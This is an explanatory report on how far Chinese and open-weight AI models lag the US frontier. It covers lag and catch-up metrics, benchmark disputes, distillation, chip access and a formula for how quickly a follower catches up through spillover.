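# Falling six months behind in frontier AI: what a company or country loses, and why it matters who is ahead

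## What it means to be six months behind

An AI developer is six months behind when its best model can do roughly what the leading developer's best model could do six months earlier. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested up to then. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released in August 2025, and so estimated the lag at about eight months.

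How much a six-month gap matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. One common measure of progress is the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated that this length doubles about every four months. On that trend, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts of evidence published before December 2025, estimated a doubling time of seven months, at which the model behind would handle tasks about 55% as long.

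### How developers make and release a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly the parts of an artificial neural network affect one another. During training, software runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to maths and programming problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

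Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes three uses for it: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three need the same chips, so a developer short of compute can expand one use only by cutting another.

A country can be far behind in compute but much closer in model quality. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. Other inputs are even weaker guides to who leads. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful compute. Qian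 also distinguishes a lead in frontier models from how widely people use AI and who makes money from it. A country could be behind in models and still make better use of the ones it has.

A developer chooses how other people can use its model. Most leading American companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. It usually isn't open source, because the developer doesn't publish the training data or the software that trained the model, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

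### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date. Outsiders can't test systems that a company hasn't released, so researchers usually use a narrower definition. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, defines the frontier as the highest-scoring model that is publicly or commercially available on a given day. It ranks models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes by combining results from many standard tests into a single number, on a scale where GPT-5 is fixed at 150.

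The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment, and its size depends on the scale used to measure it. In early December 2026, the leading public model is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and the leading Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI. They score 65 and 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that they score 368 and 337 on the same firm's Progress Index, which the firm built for comparisons over time. Kimi is therefore more than a quarter below Claude on the first index and less than a tenth below on the second, and neither figure shows how much worse it is at any particular task.

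Calendar lag avoids some of these problems by measuring the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Raschka uses a simple method, which takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a public closed model had matched it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by four months on average, or 8 points on its index.

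A lag needs a date attached because it grows even when the follower's model stays the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind. The lag will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped today. It would equal the lag if the follower kept up its present speed, but the follower probably wouldn't. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

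A follower that is six months behind can take longer than six months to catch up, even if the leader stops improving. Suppose both gain 2 points a month on some scale, and the follower is 12 points lower. The capability gap is 12 points, and the calendar lag is 6 months, because the leader passed the follower's present level 6 months ago. Suppose also that only 0.4 of the follower's 2 monthly points come from its own research and 1.6 from imitating the leader, and that imitation closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month (here about 13 per cent). If the leader stops, the follower's progress slows as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to imitate. The follower is still 3.7 points behind after 6 months and draws level only after about 12.

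Gan builds this mechanism into a model of two rival countries. The model's scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts 0.058 below the leader, which corresponds to a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12. The 12 months are an assumption taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That group of forecasters judged the American lead over China to be about 4 to 8 months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much of China's progress comes from American models and ideas. Nobody has measured this effect. Its direction seems fairly secure, since any follower that relies on imitation will slow down as it gets close, but the factor of two is a guess.

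The difference between the lag and the time needed to catch up matters for policy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued in a passage Qian quotes that democracies can slow their AI development by no more than their lead over authoritarian rivals. If a country leads by 6 months but its rival needs 12 to catch up, the country could stop completely for a year before the rival drew level. Someone who looked only at the lag would think it had six months.

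### Looking back and looking forward

Calendar lag measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. This is a matter of record, though the figure depends partly on which test is used. How long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research.

scaling01 worked out both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Looking back, its estimated score on Epoch's index fell between those of two OpenAI models, one released 5.3 months before it and the other 4.4 months before. Developers release models in steps, so there is rarely an exact match and the honest answer is a range.

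For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Mythos Preview's estimated score was 161, against 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. On the trend for Chinese models, they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the Mythos announcement. On its own steeper trend, Moonshot would reach it in late December 2026, after about 8.6 months. Moonshot was therefore about 5 months behind on the backward-looking measure and nearly 9 on the forward-looking one, mostly because Mythos Preview was a large improvement and the backward-looking measure excludes the leader's progress since it passed Moonshot's current level.

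The forecast may already be wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November with a higher score on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, a model that scaling01 had rated almost level with Mythos Preview. Taken at face value, that is a wait of about 7 months. The forecast used a different index and could still prove right on that one, but its range depends so much on the choice of trend line and test that it deserves little trust to the nearest month.

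A forecast of this kind also differs from catch-up time, though both use a fixed target. The forecast assumes that the leader keeps releasing better models and the follower can keep learning from them, while catch-up time assumes that the follower has no new models to learn from.

### Released and internal models

All of these figures compare released models. Companies also run models internally, sometimes for months before releasing them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these systems as an area where outsiders know especially little. The estimated gap can change by months depending on whether it is measured from a model's first internal use or its release.

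Consider Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model released on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's count it was 175 days behind, because it matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached at its launch on 9 June. But Anthropic had announced the roughly equal Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its employees had had access to a version since 24 February. Counting from April, Ergo was 238 days behind. Counting from February, it was 280 days behind, or more than nine months where the public record shows less than six. (This assumes that the February version was as good as the one Anthropic announced, which scaling01 warns is uncertain.)

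Which date to use depends on the purpose. The release date matters to a business choosing a supplier, because it can only buy what is on sale. For someone worried about AI speeding up AI research, the relevant date is February, when Anthropic's staff could start using the model. Followers have unreleased models too, so the lag between internal systems could be longer or shorter than the public one. scaling01 suspects it is longer, arguing that the leading American companies have been holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over dangerous capabilities.

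### Three kinds of rival

A follower's losses also depend on who is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, answer to the same government, courts and regulators. If one falls behind the other, it can lose customers, revenue and staff, but their country has not fallen behind.

A second kind of rival is a foreign government together with the companies in its territory, which at present mostly means the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American developer. The trailing side can't appeal to an authority above both governments, and it has to consider that the other government might use the better models against it or cut off its access to them.

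The remaining kind is a model that anyone can download. Once it is released, its maker no longer controls who uses it or for what. For a leader, the lag of open-weight models is roughly the time until a capability that it alone has, and can refuse to sell, becomes available to everyone, including criminals. A company or country far behind never needs to be further back than the best open-weight model, provided it has the compute to run it. This is a real constraint at the frontier, since Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to serve.

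These kinds overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a foreign rival's industry and is also free to download. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the leading Chinese developers give away their best models, which also have users in the United States. An American firm that runs V4 Pro on its own machines benefits from Chinese research, and Beijing cannot switch the model off. For an American company selling access to a closed model, though, V4 Pro is a competitor priced close to the cost of the electricity and chips. Amazon Ergo is also downloadable, but it comes from a company under the same government as OpenAI and Anthropic.

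## How far behind the followers are

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to nine months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary partly because the lag itself changes with every major release, and partly because researchers choose different tests and convert scores into months in different ways.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best Chinese score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the last day on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It reached 14 because Chinese developers did not surpass GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until May 2024.

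Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag figures for Chinese and open-weight models largely describe the same developers' work. Epoch's figure for open-weight models, four months for January to May 2026, is well below the figure for Chinese models, but the two figures cover different periods and use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the rule used to measure it. The best open-weight models were 8 points below the frontier on average, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, the frontier takes about 7 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12) to rise 8 points, but the reported lag is 4 months.

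The difference comes mostly from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. Every score is an estimate, so the researchers recalculated the index many times, each time with a new random sample of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which means an open model can count as level with a closed model that is probably better. When they instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

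Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. On the strict rule, the frontier passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, so the lag was five months. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model from December, scored 154.2, only 2.6 points above Kimi. If the recalculations could not clearly separate those two models, the lag would be counted from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released a model that scored 155.9, and it would be half as long, at two and a half months.

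The remaining one-month difference between the estimates of six and seven months is well within the margin of error. Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which converts to 6 to 9 months. For most purposes, six or seven months is a better estimate than four, which is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

### CAISI's exam method

CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro uses a method from psychological testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

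$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits each model's ability and each task's difficulty to the record of successes and failures, then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

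DeepSeek's own results gave a very different picture. They put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to use:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
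| Translating software between programming languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

On the top three tests in the table, DeepSeek's model is more than 30 percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On the other six of CAISI's nine tests, including three not in the table, it is never more than 7 points behind.

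This makes the result sensitive to how CAISI weights the tests. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so the three tests with large gaps carry about half the total weight. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. A single ability score also hides how uneven V4 Pro's abilities are, since it beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests.

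In CAISI's defence, it chose its tests before it saw the results, and a private test is harder for a developer to train for. The strongest support comes from Epoch AI, whose separate index puts V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 came out eight and a half months before V4 Pro, so the two organisations found nearly the same lag using different tests and calculations.

The gap can be shorter than eight months. In June 2026 another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

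### Cyber skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber skills alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from work for a technical novice to work for an expert with over ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

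The other kind of test is a simulated network that the model must break into unaided. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. This lag is longer than the one on the single tasks, which could matter because a real attack is more like the network, although the simulated networks have no defenders. But AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

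Press reports have overstated these findings. NDTV presented the UK result as a sign that Chinese models were catching up in general, and quoted a technology executive who expected that "soon there won't be a gap at all". AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about other skills from its tests. It also declined to predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability it had seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had cited a lag of four to eight months in general ability, using other organisations' data.

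Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was still behind on cyber, by six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The tests differ from AISI's, so this doesn't prove that the gap had widened, but it suggests that the gap wasn't closing quickly. Tom's Hardware repeated the error in the other direction, reporting Barry's cyber figure as a gap in intelligence.

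### Why 2.7% can also mean several months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the underlying scores, which come from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

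That percentage has almost no meaning, because the zero on a rating scale like Arena's is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no vote would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The 39-point difference is meaningful, because on a standard rating scale of this kind it implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

Percentages on other indexes have the same problem. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, 3% below the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. But scores had risen only 36 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5, so the 5-point gap was about a seventh of all the progress in more than three years. Kimi was more than four months behind, because OpenAI had released a better model on 5 March. Both figures are correct, but the gap in months is much more informative than the percentage.

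Stanford's comparison over time, as The Next Web reports it, also mixes two measures. The gap fell to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but the earlier figures are differences in test scores and the later one is a ratio of ratings, so the fall can't be read as a trend. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, still used a percentage, putting the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

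Arena votes also reflect only the differences people notice. Two models may answer an everyday question equally well even if one is much better at a day-long programming job. Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, when Epoch's index put it months behind.

### What test scores leave out

A developer can raise a model's test scores without improving its real work by as much. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes companies buying training data for the tests on which they trail, and says this is standard across much of the industry. It accepts GLM-5.3's high scores as genuine but says the model is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than its leading American competitors. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, so its figures may understate the gap.

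The choice of tests can also change which model comes out ahead. The Chinese company Moonshot published results for its model Kimi K3 on 35 tests. By scaling01's count, Kimi beat three American models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 30, 19 and 12 of them respectively. A comparison that used only those last 12 tests would put Kimi ahead of Fable 5, even though Kimi didn't beat it on most of the 35.

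We also can't determine from a lag in months how large a lead is enough. When Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a larger US lead over China how large it would need to be, none had a clear answer.

### Lags between companies

A country's lag is that of its best company, and many other companies are much further behind. The table below shows how far behind each developer's best public model was on 13 August 2026, based on scores from Epoch AI. Each lag starts on the day any company first released a model with a higher score.

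| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 2 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6 |
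| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20 |

OpenAI's two-month lag behind Anthropic is effectively a tie, since its score is less than a point lower and the margins of error are several times larger than that gap. In the summer of 2026, Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the frontier than the best Chinese developers, so America's lead over China came from Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

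A company's position can change in a day. On 12 August, Google's best model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, and the company was eight months behind the frontier. The next day it released Gemini 3.7 Flash and gained almost three months. Meta gained more in April 2026. Its best model was a year old and nearly 19 months behind before the company released Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind. A company's lag on any one day may therefore reflect its release schedule as much as its research.

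### Unreleased models

All these comparisons leave out internal models. According to ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, they probably understate the American lead, because Chinese developers tend to rush their models out while Anthropic and OpenAI hold theirs back. The analysis adds about two months to correct for this, raising Epoch's seven-month average to about nine. The correction is a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies has the data to check.

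### November and December 2026

Estimates of China's lag rose again in the autumn. In September, the software organisation Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that tighter limits on chips and on training with American models' outputs could, if they worked, leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Chinese models had also fallen in the rankings. In July, Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. American companies had released better models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests to the index on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. The fall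 in the rankings therefore overstates how much further behind Chinese developers had fallen.

ChinaTalk's December estimate that China is six to seven months behind matches the figure from 80,000 Hours. Raschka's count for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days on 3 December, is about half as long. That count is recent, but it covers one model on one index, which was not the index that showed the 18-point gap. ChinaTalk's figure relies on Epoch's average since 2023, so a change over a single autumn would barely affect it. For public models, a lag of three to seven months fits the December evidence, and the upper half of that range is more likely because open models often do worse on private tests.

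## How a follower keeps pace with the leader

China's best models are only about half a year behind despite its shortage of compute, largely because a given level of capability takes less and less compute to reach once someone has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the training compute needed for a given test score falls. The median estimate is 16-fold a year, so a follower that waits six months needs only a quarter of the compute. A weighted average of the same data gives about 60-fold a year, which would cut the follower's need to about an eighth. The rate is very uncertain, but even the lower estimate would spare a follower most of the compute the leader needed.

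The leader can't copy proven methods for reaching its next level, because nobody has reached it before. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more, both those shared across the industry and those that particular companies kept to themselves. A leader therefore has to rely on more compute for most of its progress, while a follower can partly make up for having less by using methods that already work.

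### Ideas, staff and training data

Published methods are the easiest to copy. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training recipe and data of its GPT-3 model in detail, and in 2022 Google published measurements of how performance improves with compute and data. Companies now disclose far less, Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They still expect most frontier developers in both countries to understand the basics well. If they're right, a follower now learns little from publications, except when a company explains a recent breakthrough.

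A follower also saves effort by knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). Several other companies released their own within months, some using several times less training compute, although OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 worked. Sometimes the leader's success determines what the follower works on. According to a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not launched in 2022. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

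A follower that knows what works still needs time to catch up. A new training run might take three months, as Epoch AI points out, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests they can't simply copy what others have found.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move both to and from the leader. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang says that Chinese researchers also go to the United States because they can use more compute there. For now, movement between the two countries probably helps the leader at least as much as the follower. That could change,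 because more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that a growing number stay to work there.

Training data gets cheaper with age too. Developers buy sets of practice tasks, each with software that lets a model attempt the task and checks whether it succeeded. According to ChinaTalk, frontier companies pay a premium for the newest sets, and a few months later the sellers often offer them to more buyers for far less. ChinaTalk gives the example of a follower paying a tenth of the original price, but that figure is only illustrative, and nobody seems to have published real prices.

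### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, then trains its own model to produce similar text. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, distinguishes such authorised uses from adversarial distillation, in which a developer copies a rival's model without permission.

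Copying is cheaper because the leader has already found solutions that work. Frontier developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a hard problem and learns from the ones that succeed. A follower that distils the leader's model gets the successful solutions without having to run the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. So a growing share of the leader's spending goes to finding solutions that a follower can see, at least in part, in the model's answers.

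DeepSeek's experiments show both the benefits and the limits of training one model on another's outputs. The company trained several smaller models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model.

| Model | Active parameters | Hard competition maths (AIME) | Easier competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
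| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86% of R1's score on the easier maths test but only 36% of its score on the harder one. The easier test alone would greatly overstate how much ability had passed from R1 to the smaller model. Epoch AI guesses from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A follower still has to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

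Copying seems to have grown quickly in 2026. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as LawAI recounts. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months. These figures come from Anthropic, which campaigns for the US government to restrict distillation and chip sales. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, says the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's design, but the White House says Moonshot used illicitly obtained data.

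Not every Chinese developer distils American models. Anthropic's February report attributed distillation to three Chinese companies, and the newsletter Interconnected, whose author visited most of China's leading AI companies, objects to blaming the whole country for it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese press reports cited by AI Under Heaven, one of his reasons was that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would rarely let ByteDance pull ahead.

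### Chips and theft

China can't make enough good AI chips itself. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Chinese factories also make too little of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

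The gap in the compute that companies can use is smaller, because China gets much of its compute from American chips. It buys some of these legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just below the export limits. Smugglers supply others, and one network moved or tried to move chips worth at least $160 million. Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

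ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they sit in much larger clusters. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

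All estimates of China's total AI compute are rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source and estimated the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of compute. A separate calculation based on how much compute China's AI models need gave nearly the same answer, but the author was confident only that the figure was correct to within a factor of ten.

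Theft is the hardest route to assess because there is no good public estimate of how much it has contributed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists industrial espionage as one of China's main ways to close the gap, alongside chips and distillation. Stolen weights would give a follower the leader's model immediately and without training, though the follower would still need chips to run it. Stolen research ideas would help more slowly.

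### How many months spillover is worth

The measured lag already includes all this help from American advances, and without it Chinese models would be further behind. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that how much further behind they would be matters more for policy than the lag itself, and that distillation deserves the most attention because it is both important and fixable.

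The Institute for Progress made the best-known estimate, which ChinaTalk summarises. It starts with the 16-fold American advantage in compute, which allows for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation halves the lead to about 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured.

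The two figures are easier to compare in doublings. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months if all four are worth the same amount of time. The 6.5 months gained from distillation then equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The 16-fold figure is the weak point, because other estimates of the compute gap range from about five to 100 times. Dan Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven times, and AI Futures Project has used a figure of five. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put it at 10 to 100 times in remarks reported by eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. These estimates are not fully comparable, since some compare whole countries and others compare leading companies.

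At 3.25 months per doubling, a sevenfold advantage equals a lead of only about 9 months, so spillover would need to cut 2 months to leave the measured lag of 7. A 100-fold advantage equals a lead of nearly 22 months, and spillover would need to cut 15. The match between the Institute's calculation and the measured lag is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that distillation is important.

ChinaTalk thinks spillover is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because the Institute for Progress counted only distillation and not cheaper data, stolen secrets or research ideas. Saif Khan, in the Hindustan Times article, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate may not be independent, since he has written on China's AI for the Institute.

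### Chinese efficiency

The lag may also be short because Chinese companies use their chips better. They have a strong incentive to, and they have produced important methods for saving compute, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. A company short of chips may also be more willing to try a risky idea, because a failed experiment on a small training run wastes less money.

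Epoch AI argues that efficiency helps a follower close the gap only if the leader gains less from it. Methods spread in both directions, and spread especially easily from Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. The leaders also have more compute for testing ideas, and some of the best ideas save more compute at larger scale. Most of the major advances so far, including the modern language model and the reasoning model, came from OpenAI and Google.

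Epoch's reply seems right about the frontier. R1 is a less impressive counterexample than it looks, because it came after o1 and it is usually easier to follow than to go first. But the reply doesn't show that all companies are equally efficient. Mertens and colleagues found clear differences between developers, some of which could repeatedly make good small models with less compute. Efficiency can therefore help a company sell cheap models that are good enough, even if it doesn't help the company reach the frontier.

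### Gan's catch-up formula

Gan's model gives a formula for how much longer than the lag it takes to catch up. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and spillover adds a fixed share *δ* of the capability gap *G*. The follower's total speed is

$$a + \delta G$$

This explains how a follower can stay about the same distance behind for years. If the gap widens, spillover increases and the follower speeds up. If the gap narrows, the follower slows down. When the leader moves at a constant speed *ν*, which is faster than *a*, the gap settles at the level where both move equally fast:

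$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri gives spillover a larger role. He argues that AI advantages disappear within months because capabilities spread quickly, and cites a performance gap that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But such percentages are a poor guide to the size of a lead. Spillover has so far limited the American lead without removing it, and Chinese models have stayed at least four months behind since 2023.

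Now suppose that the leader stops. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G)$$

If the gap was *G₀* when the leader stopped, the solution after *t* months is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Setting G(t) = 0 and solving for the time gives

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

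The fraction δG₀/a is the important part. It compares spillover with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, and Gan calls it *u*. A follower that had been keeping pace was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind, so the catch-up time is longer than the lag by a factor of

$$\frac{(1 + u)\ln(1 + u)}{u}$$

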